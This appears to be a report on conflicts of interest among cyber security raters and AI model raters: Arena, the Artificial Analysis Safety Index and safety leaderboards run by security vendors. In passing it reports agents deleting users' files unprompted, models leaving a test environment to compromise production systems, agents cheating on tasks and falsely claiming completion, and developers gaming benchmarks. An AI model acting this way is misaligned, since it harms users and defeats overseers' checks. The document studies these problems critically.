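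A low score can therefore bring the rater business, because a supplier whose customer complains about its score has a reason to subscribe, see the detailed findings and fix the problems. One reader of Krebs on Security, whose employer used SecurityScorecard, called this "a racket". Another replied that at least one rater lets an organisation see its findings for free if an existing customer invites it. Anonymous comments are weak evidence of what raters do, but they show that some of the people responsible for security at scored companies distrust the raters.

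A rater has a reason to be lenient with a scored organisation once it becomes a customer. Baghai and Becker found that Indian credit rating agencies were lenient with their consulting clients. There seems to be no comparable study of cyber raters. It would need scores from several raters for the same organisations and a list of each rater's customers. India's regulator ordered credit rating agencies to disclose what they earn from the organisations they rate, but no regulator has ordered cyber raters to do the same.

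Some raters also have owners with potential conflicts of interest. Moody's announced in September 2021 that it would invest $250 million in Bitsight and become its largest shareholder. Moody's earns fees from companies that issue bonds, and Bitsight scores many of those companies, so a harsh score could annoy one of Moody's clients. No evidence has emerged that this has affected a score. The payment company Mastercard owns RiskRecon and does business with many of the banks and retailers that RiskRecon may be asked to rate.

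### Secret formulas and disputed scores

Banks were among the first to object to the secrecy of the scores. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017), JPMorgan's head of information security, Rohan Amin, complained that the raters used proprietary methods and had not been open about how they produced the ratings. Raters have since explained more, and SecurityScorecard has published an outline of its formula. But *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) still describes the industry's exact scoring rules as secret.

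Raters have a commercial reason to keep their formulas secret, since competitors could copy them. Secrecy also makes scores harder to game. Before 2008, banks gamed credit ratings with the help of the rating agencies' own software. If a cyber rater told a company the exact effect of every possible repair, the company could work out the formula and make only the cheapest repairs that raise its score.

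Hanad and colleagues tried to find a compromise by training a second model to imitate the secret formula, using 5,188 sets of results from a commercial rater. A company can use this model to estimate how much a planned repair would raise its score, without the rater having to reveal exact answers. The imitation was less accurate for poorly scored organisations, which tended to have fewer features that the rater could check. It also predicts only the change in the score, and the correlations behind the scores do not show whether the repair would make a breach less likely.

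The reader who complained about a racket described spending a lot of time on faults that SecurityScorecard could see while real problems inside the network remained. If many companies do this, visible faults will gradually become a less reliable sign of general neglect, and a formula tuned on old breaches will become less accurate. A rater can respond by changing its measures and weights, but Beauchesne, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, warned that sudden changes of method disrupt the risk models of companies that use the ratings.

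In 2017, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce brought raters and rated companies together to agree on the *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings*. Forty-four companies signed, according to CFO. Under the principles, a rated organisation may see its own rating and the data that change it, challenge the rating, and supply corrections. The rater should have an appeals procedure and must protect any confidential information it receives during a dispute. Other principles cover independence, validation and the management of changes in method.

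These rights are useful because many errors concern addresses, which the organisation is well placed to correct. SecurityScorecard says that users must be able to verify both its findings and the addresses it attributes to them. However, corrections will raise scores more often than they lower them, because companies have a strong incentive to report faults that belong to somebody else and little incentive to report faults the rater has missed. This will be especially true of companies with the staff to check their findings regularly. Paying customers may therefore end up with better scores even if the rater treats everybody equally.

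The principles also say that raters should not publicise an individual organisation's rating (SecurityScorecard, 2025). This spares companies embarrassment over a score that may be wrong and avoids pointing attackers towards weak targets. It also prevents outsiders from testing the scores against later breaches. ExxonMobil's FICO score became public in 2018 because FICO mistakenly included it in an email to subscribers. FICO replied that the score came from a test system and was not based on current or complete data.

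Signing the principles is voluntary, and the Chamber is not neutral. In 2018 it worked with FICO, a sponsor of the principles, to score more than 2,500 American companies and invite them to sign up for their results. Bitsight used the principle on validation to attack its competitors, writing that all of them were "just checking their own homework".

No financial regulator appears to supervise cyber raters as the SEC and ESMA supervise credit rating agencies. Regulation may still be increasing demand for their scores. Hanad and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to continuously monitor the risks posed by their technology suppliers. A bank can buy scores to help it comply, but the duty falls on the bank, and a rater does not break the Act by selling it an inaccurate score. Unlike American credit rating agencies, which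 must publish default rates, cyber raters need not publish breach rates by grade, so most of the published figures are ones the raters chose to release.

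## Arena, a leaderboard paid by the companies it ranks

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by which answers its users prefer, not by how safe the models are. This report includes it because it is the largest commercial AI rater that takes money from the companies it ranks. Outside researchers audited its rankings in 2025, and Arena published its side of the dispute in a reply. In October 2026 Arena added a separate ranking of safety-related behaviour.

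### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the names. Hiding the names stops famous brands from attracting votes, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) showed that a determined user can get around this by asking a model to identify itself before voting.

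A plain count of wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and video games. It gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model should win about 64 per cent of its battles against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 51 per cent against one rated 10 points lower.

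The method can compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. But it assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample and that the kinds of prompts stay the same over time. Much of the criticism of Arena concerns practices that break these assumptions.

A vote also shows only which answer a user preferred. Users cannot always tell whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as preference. Votes are even less informative about safety, because a person who asks for dangerous instructions will probably prefer the model that provides them.

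### From university project to company

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, it had no revenue before it incorporated in April 2025. The next month it raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation. In September 2025 it launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations. Developers and other companies pay to have Arena's users test their models, and the price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts they use.

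The business grew quickly. In January 2026, LMArena announced that it had raised another $150 million, and The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) put its valuation at $1.7 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the paid service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year. In October, Arena announced a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

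Arena sells private tests to developers it ranks on its public leaderboard, although they do not buy their place on it. By selling to companies it rates, Arena resembles the Indian credit rating agencies that were too lenient with their consulting clients. Nobody appears to have tested whether Arena's customers rank higher than they should.

Sacra points out that Arena has a strong reason to avoid favouritism, because its evaluation service would lose value if developers thought customers could buy a better rank. Credit rating agencies made the same argument about their reputations before 2008. Sacra also infers from how fast Arena grew that its early revenue came from a few large customers. If six companies had provided all of that revenue, at least one would have provided more than 15 per cent, the threshold for financial independence used in some other fields. Arena does not appear to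 have published how much each developer pays.

### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of Arena. It covers January 2024 to April 2025, before Arena had any paid product, and combines several sources on about 2 million battles and 243 models. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, a model developer that competes on the leaderboard. In November 2024, Cohere asked Arena why one of its models seemed to appear in so few battles. During those discussions, Cohere learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once.

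The researchers looked for these hidden versions by collecting random battles from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. A developer could see each variant's score and publish only the one it preferred.

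Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so these counts are approximate. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, and Meta may have tested far fewer variants at other times.

A second problem arose when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules. Even if the first score was accurate for the customized model, it could have misled anyone who downloaded the standard one.

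Arena rejected the accusation that it had secretly favoured a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It adds that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That is a good answer to any suggestion that Arena shut Cohere out, although Singh and colleagues say Cohere submitted private variants only for their study.

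Arena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing policy had not said so clearly, and a developer that did not know about the option could not use it.

Customers' fees cannot explain these practices, because Arena started charging only months later. But it already depended on developers for access to unreleased models. A rater can therefore be influenced by the companies it rates before any of them pays it.

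### How selection raises a score

Suppose a developer submits ten identical models, each with a true score of 1,200. Each measured score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes give when the opponents are evenly matched. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1,215 on average, so a developer that publishes only that score gains about 15 points even though every vote is honest.

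The table below shows the average gain for other numbers of identical models.

| Identical models tested | Average gain with a standard error of 10 points | Average gain with a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. More votes reduce it, but halving the standard error takes four times as many.

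Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice and reported a much larger effect. In their summary of the results, they report that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. These figures cannot describe the same simulation, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain.

LMArena correctly objected that the size of the gain depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' scores. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is far more than chance produces after a thousand votes, so most of the simulated gain must have come from real differences in quality between the variants.

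Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that gains from luck disappear as votes accumulate, and that helping developers find a variant that is really better is part of a benchmark's job. In its own simulation with real battle data and identical models, Arena found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the standard error with 3,000 votes would be about 6 points, which implies a gain of about 14 by the method used for the table.

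Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores did not really differ because their confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, so the experiment doesn't show a fault in how Arena counts votes. But a developer that could discard the lower score would still have moved past those four models by luck.

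The second experiment used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real. Each experiment tested only one pair, so the results show that selection can change a model's rank, but not how much it usually does.

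Arena's defence is stronger when candidate models really differ than when one scores higher by luck. But as Singh and colleagues explain, a developer often finishes with several candidates that are good at different tasks. Choosing by Arena score favours the one that best suits Arena's users, who may want different things from the developer's other customers. If a safety rater offered private tests, developers would likewise release whichever variant did best on them, and the public would be safer only if those tests tracked real harm.

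The error in a model's score due to luck shrinks after release because Arena keeps collecting votes. A score that was 15 points too high after 1,200 votes would be about 8 points too high after 2,400 and less than 2 after 12,000. But developers advertise a new model's rank and journalists report it in the first days, when the error is largest.

### Unequal access to prompts and votes

A developer that takes part in Arena also learns what Arena's users ask, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. On some days a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3 per cent.

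The two sides also disputed how much data went to open models. Arena said the researchers put the share at 8.8 per cent, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9 per cent. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models, whose developers publish more than the trained parameters, and 29.7 per cent for other open-weight models. These add up to 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure, so most of this disagreement is about how to define an open model.

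Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. They also ran each version on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

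| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 per cent | 66.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 42.7 per cent | 64.4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 49.9 per cent | 65.9 per cent |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on prompts like Arena's but did not improve its general knowledge. LMArena replied that this proved nothing about the live leaderboard, because the test used, ArenaHard, is fixed and involves no human votes. LMArena is right that the result does not translate directly into Arena points. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlate closely with Arena's rankings, but that correlation might weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

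Arena has since published stronger evidence that training on its votes can raise a model's live ranking. In October 2026 it reported training an open image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its users' votes and explicit quality criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live leaderboard for image generation. It may now make better pictures, and the result may not carry over to text, but a developer with millions of Arena votes still has a clear advantage on Arena over one without them.

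Arena says it shows the best models in more battles to give users a better experience. It also weights the votes, which it says prevents the unequal sampling from biasing the scores. But even with weighting, developers whose models appear in more battles receive more information.

### Models that stopped appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 87.8 per cent of open-weight models and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

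Retiring models matters because the prompts change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but stopped competing in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models, the researchers shifted the battles from one kind of task to another and removed one model halfway through. The final ranking differed from the ranking when all four competed throughout. They designed the simulation to make the problem visible, so it is weak evidence of how many real rankings are wrong.

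### What Arena changed

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026), fully adopts one of Singh and colleagues' five main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw an unreleased model during testing |
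| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, with no limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model for its age, price or performance, with no rule about equal shares |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty | Models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
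| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Other changes address the Llama 4 episode. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model to the public, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Once Arena begins testing a public model, no one can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. But the developer may still choose the system prompt, so the ranked model could behave differently from the one customers use. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before each conversation.

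Arena also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. In 2025 it promised to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, so the rule now covers more cases. The rule is also less precise, because Arena originally promised to wait for 2,000 new votes and now requires only "enough".

The central criticism still stands because readers can see that a score is preliminary but not whether the developer chose it from two variants or from 40. Arena has published its ranking software and says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases. But it releases only some of its data, which excluded the private battles when Singh and colleagues checked. Outsiders could therefore check how the published scores were calculated, but not how many scores went unpublished.

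### Selective publication and rating shopping

Publishing only the best of several private variants is a form of rating shopping. It has the same statistical effect as a bank taking one security to several agencies before 2008, although on Arena a developer takes several versions of a product to one rater.

Some differences from credit ratings favour Arena. Choosing the highest rating didn't make a bank's security any less risky, whereas a developer that picks the best variant may release a better model. New votes also start to correct a lucky score within days, while some AAA mortgage securities took years to default.

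In other ways, Arena's readers are worse off than bond investors were. Bond investors knew which agencies might have rated a security and could ask why one was missing. Only Arena and the developer know how many variants were tested privately. Arena also has a financial reason to allow many variants. Sacra believes that testing before release brings in a large share of Arena's revenue, and customers pay by volume. When Singh and colleagues proposed a limit of three variants per developer, it would not have cost Arena money, but it probably would now.

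Publishing all the scores would remove most of the problem without banning private tests. Developers might object that this would reveal unfinished products. Publishing only the number of variants beside each score would reveal much less and would let readers estimate how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

### Private test data

Other raters keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Bansal and Maini accept that this makes a test harder to game, but they warn about raters that also sell training data to the companies they rate. Their main example is Scale AI, which ran a leaderboard with private questions and listed OpenAI and Cohere among its customers. Such a company could deliberately choose questions that suit its clients' models, or favour them by accident if the same people write the training data and judge the answers.

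They tested the accidental kind with two imaginary companies, using GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for their staff. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers used each set to train a copy of the same small model. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7 per cent of the time, and Claude chose its own 60.9 per cent of the time. On an Arena-style scale, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o was the judge and trailed by 81 when Claude was.

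None of the training questions reappeared in the test for either judge, so the difference came only from taste. But AI judges may be more partial than people. In September 2026, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70 per cent more often than humans did. Human experts might therefore show a smaller bias than the experiment suggests, and nobody was paying the simulated judges to hide or correct their bias.

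Bansal and Maini propose that raters disclose their financial ties to developers and keep training work separate from evaluation. Arena's prompts come from the public, so it does not have a secret test set. But it shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve, so it also supplies useful training data to companies it ranks. Raters that keep private safety questions face the same conflict if they sell services to developers.

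### The Alignment Index

In October 2026, on the day it announced its latest funding, Arena also began rating models on conduct that bears directly on safety. It compared 27 models in 90,000 sessions in which users had them work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools and files. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena checks whether models take actions the user did not request, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

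This has better construct validity as a safety measure than a preference vote. Some of the conduct it records, such as deleting a user's files without permission, is itself harmful. The sessions also come from real use, so a model is less likely to detect a test and behave unusually well.

The index is much less informative about rare and severe harms. It covers about 3,300 sessions per model on average, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would have only about a 28 per cent chance of appearing at all. Ordinary users also seldom give a model the opportunity to help with a weapon or attack a power grid.

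Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Outsiders can't tell from this order whether commercial ties affected the results, because any honest ranking would also put some large developers first. Arena argued in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and said it was taking on this role. Readers can't judge its neutrality without knowing which of the 27 models belong to paying customers and whether developers could try several variants on the index before release.

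## The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company best known for ranking AI models by intelligence, speed and price, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index uses prepared tests to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how willing they are to answer harmless ones, whereas Arena's Alignment Index records what models do in users' own sessions. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), also presents a taxonomy of AI risks that the company developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and 24 other organisations. Some of these partners make AI models and others sell protection for them, so many have a commercial interest in what the index covers.

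### The tests and the harms

The index combines five evaluations and covered 56 models at launch. Four come from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when users try common ways around its refusals.

FORTRESS belongs to Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations. It contains 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety, and 500 harmless prompts that resemble them. OR-Bench focuses on over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request because the subject is sensitive. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a full collection of about 80,000 prompts, including some toxic ones so that a model cannot do well by answering everything.

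The taxonomy has five risk areas, but the first version of the index tests only parts of two. The table gives examples from each area.

| Risk area | In the index now | Left for later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive hacking | Malicious use of tools, extraction of safety policies |
| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, theft of the model |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
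| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, manipulative design, sycophancy |
| Bias | None | Profiling of people, marginalisation |

Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out areas such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but the division is not entirely consistent. Artificial Analysis also postponed non-consensual sexual imagery, possibly for practical reasons, although hardly anyone defends it.

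Offensive hacking is a harder case, because defenders use the same techniques as attackers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) notes that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and advises testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. Any cyber score therefore involves some of the judgement that Artificial Analysis hoped to avoid.

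### How a weight can decide a ranking

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis includes the second rate because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The first rate has more weight because the harms are so serious.

Suppose model A refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 per cent and answers 95 per cent. With an ordinary (arithmetic) weighted mean, each model's score is

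w × R + (1 − w) × C

where R is the share of harmful requests it refuses, C is the share of harmless requests it answers and w is the weight on refusals. A is 9 points better at refusing and B is 25 points better at answering. A therefore leads only if 9w is greater than 25(1 − w), which means that refusals must count for more than about 74 per cent of the score. A rater that counted refusals twice as heavily as answers would still put B first.

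The result also depends on the kind of mean. A weighted geometric mean raises each rate to the power of its weight and multiplies the two together, while a harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the rates' reciprocals. Both penalise a low rate on either half of the test more heavily than an arithmetic mean does, which puts A at a disadvantage.

| Kind of mean | Refusal weight above which A leads | A's score at a weight of 75 per cent | B's score at a weight of 75 per cent |
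|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 per cent | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Geometric | 76 per cent | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Harmonic | 79 per cent | 89.7 | 91.2 |

At a weight of 75 per cent, A comes first under the arithmetic mean and second under the other two. The difference is much larger for extreme models. A model that refused every request would score 75 out of 100 under the arithmetic mean and zero under the other two.

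No single weight suits every user, because harmful requests are more common in some settings than in others. Suppose there are 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful. A would help with 10 harmful requests and refuse 29,700 harmless ones, while B would help with 100 and refuse 4,950. Choosing A prevents 90 harmful answers but adds 24,750 refusals of harmless requests, or 275 for each harmful answer prevented. That is few if the answer would have helped somebody make a biological weapon, but many if the same information is easy to find elsewhere. If 10,000 of the requests were harmful, the figure would fall to 25. A buyer who knows both rates can choose a weight to fit its own users, so the separate rates are more useful than the combined score.

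### Refusal as a measure of safety

Refusing dangerous requests is only part of safe behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Two models that refuse equally often may therefore differ a good deal in truthfulness, which the Safety Index is not designed to measure.

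Because the index also rewards models for answering harmless requests, it is better than a simple measure of strictness. A model that becomes stricter about everything gains on one half of the score and loses on the other. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily, so five evaluations may provide much less evidence than five independent tests would.

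It can also be hard to decide what counts as a refusal. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in August 2025, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user might be planning a celebration or making explosives. OpenAI therefore began training models to keep their answers safe, not just to decide whether to answer. A model trained this way might discuss the subject in general terms and leave out dangerous details. A test that scores every answer as either a refusal or compliance misclassifies that one. The Stanford AIMS Lab's version of OR-Bench identifies refusals by typical phrases, so it would probably count a vague and harmless answer to a toxic prompt as a failure.

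Refusal rates are least informative about agents. Artificial Analysis introduces its index by mentioning recent incidents in which models persistently pursued goals, often with harmful side effects. In many such incidents the user asked for something harmless, so the model had nothing to refuse. In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) cites reports of an agent that deleted a user's files unprompted and of OpenAI models that left a test environment and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Lorica blames the second incident on switched-off safety filters and weak network isolation. A model with a perfect refusal score could still do either of these things.

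Models may also refuse less when they act than when they talk. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which Robocurve put three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in control of real robot arms and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. Only 22 of 300 trials produced an explicit safety refusal, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. Robocurve did not make the same requests in a chat, so the test cannot show how much controlling the robot arms changed the models' behaviour.

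Artificial Analysis plans to cover malicious use of tools in a later version of the index. Gray Swan, one of its partners, already uses its own *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models for cyber misuse by setting them up as coding agents and having experts judge whether what the agents build is dangerous.

### Training for a public test

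Developers can train models for the four public evaluations. Artificial Analysis has reduced this problem in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. It reported in October that 60 per cent of that index is now based on private test sets or held-out answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), published on the day the index launched, shows how much training can change a safety result. The company retrained NVIDIA's open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and tested it on FORTRESS. When the model reasoned before answering, retraining lowered its risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 and raised its over-refusal score from 8.0 to 12.5 per cent. If the risk score is roughly the share of dangerous requests the model helps with, this change would raise an arithmetic mean score at any refusal weight above 30 per cent.

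Scale AI owns the test, and its red team, which tries to provoke bad behaviour from models, also built much of the retrained model's training data. Bansal and Maini warned about this combination. The retrained model may well be safer, but attackers whose requests look different from Scale AI's might succeed more often than you would expect from the new score.

### Models with and without filters

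Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate filters that detect dangerous requests or answers. It does this to simulate how a motivated wrongdoer could use each model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters.

The effect on the scores could be large. Suppose two identical models each refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests. One is released with open weights, and the other sits behind a developer's filter that stops 80 per cent of the harmful requests the model would have answered. The filtered model's refusal rate rises to 98 per cent, while the open-weight model's stays at 90. That difference matters to people worried about public misuse, but it would mislead a company that plans to put its own filter in front of whichever model it buys, since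 the same filter would make the two equally safe. Artificial Analysis helps such a buyer by distinguishing refusals by the model from refusals by the developer's service.

Other buyers use models without a filter. Scale AI gives the example of a defence agency that runs an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection, where the model itself has to detect dangerous requests. The test conditions match that use well.

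The conditions are too favorable to open-weight models in one respect. Anyone who has the trained parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing, so a high score is little evidence of what a skilled attacker could make it do. A proprietary model's score can become outdated, because its developer can change the filter or replace the model without telling users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that their statistical method can detect when the model behind a service has changed, which could help a rater decide when to repeat its tests.

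Unequal filters also complicate comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44 per cent of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent and the best two stayed under 1 per cent. Without results for the closed models with their filters removed, nobody can tell how much of such a gap comes from the models themselves.

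### Customers and partners

Artificial Analysis describes its work as independent on its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, where it also offers Optima, a product for building custom benchmarks. If developers buy such services, Artificial Analysis has the same conflict of interest as Arena. It does not appear to have published how much of its income comes from developers.

The partners' role is better documented. Artificial Analysis says that the harms in the first version are those that "industry partners identified as those of most concern", so by its own account the partners influenced the scope of the index. Among the partners, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21, Inflection, NAVER, Nous Research and Reflection develop models, while Cisco, CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer and Straiker sell security products. The partners also include MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, but not OpenAI,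 Anthropic or Google.

Six weeks earlier, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) had announced a white paper from NVIDIA and Microsoft with a risk taxonomy, evaluations and controls for businesses that use open-weight models. The taxonomy that accompanies the index appears to build on that work.

Some partners also sell or supply remedies for the weaknesses the index measures. On launch day, NVIDIA announced new Nemotron models and Model Risk Bench, a framework for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, also reports that Cisco contributed models and tools, that Goodfire is developing safety monitors with NVIDIA, and that customers can run the retrained models through NVIDIA's software. Testing without filters makes low scores more likely, and low scores for open-weight models could increase demand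 for these remedies. But testing this way also makes NVIDIA's own open-weight models look worse beside proprietary rivals, so the partners do not clearly gain from the test conditions.

The omission of some harms gives more reason for suspicion. Scale AI found that another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined only 8 per cent of requests to profile people, such as by flagging job candidates who were probably foreign-born. Retraining raised this to 59 per cent. Profiling is in the taxonomy but not in the index, so this weakness cannot lower NVIDIA's score. Artificial Analysis may have left profiling out for innocent reasons. It regards bias as a matter of judgement, good public tests may not have existed, and no other developer is scored on profiling either. No evidence has emerged that a partner influenced a weight, a score or the choice of models.

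NVIDIA also contributes to the company's other rankings. NVIDIA and IBM were launch partners for the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) built in September from open benchmarks and ones its partners contributed. The company's Decision Index, which ranks models that make quick choices for other software, includes an NVIDIA test. Artificial Analysis therefore relies on help from a developer it rates, as Arena did before it had paying customers.

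The main published safeguard is openness about method. Artificial Analysis names every partner and component of the Safety Index, and outsiders can run the public tests. For the Intelligence Index, it also gives exact weights, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out principles, test settings and prompt templates. These disclosures make a miscalculated score easier to catch than a biased choice of harms. To judge that choice, readers would need to know what each partner proposed and which proposals Artificial Analysis rejected.

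## Safety leaderboards run by companies that sell AI security

Several companies that sell protection for AI models also publish free safety rankings of those models, and alarming results help their sales. Some also sell testing to the models' developers, which gives them a reason not to embarrass those developers. Indian credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation when they sold consulting to companies they rated.

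The two pressures affect different models, so they do not simply cancel out. The main buyers of testing are large developers, whose best models are mostly proprietary. Protective filters appeal most to businesses that run open-weight models themselves, without a filter supplied by the developer. A biased rater would therefore tend to rate the large developers' proprietary models too high and open-weight models too low. An honest rater might well publish the same ranking, since those large developers spend heavily on safety and run their own filters. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of bias, and readers have to look at how the rater works and who pays it.

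### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, sells both protection and testing. Its founders helped develop ways of finding weaknesses in language models, and the company adds on its website, "Now, we build the solution that protects them." Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, the same day Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index.

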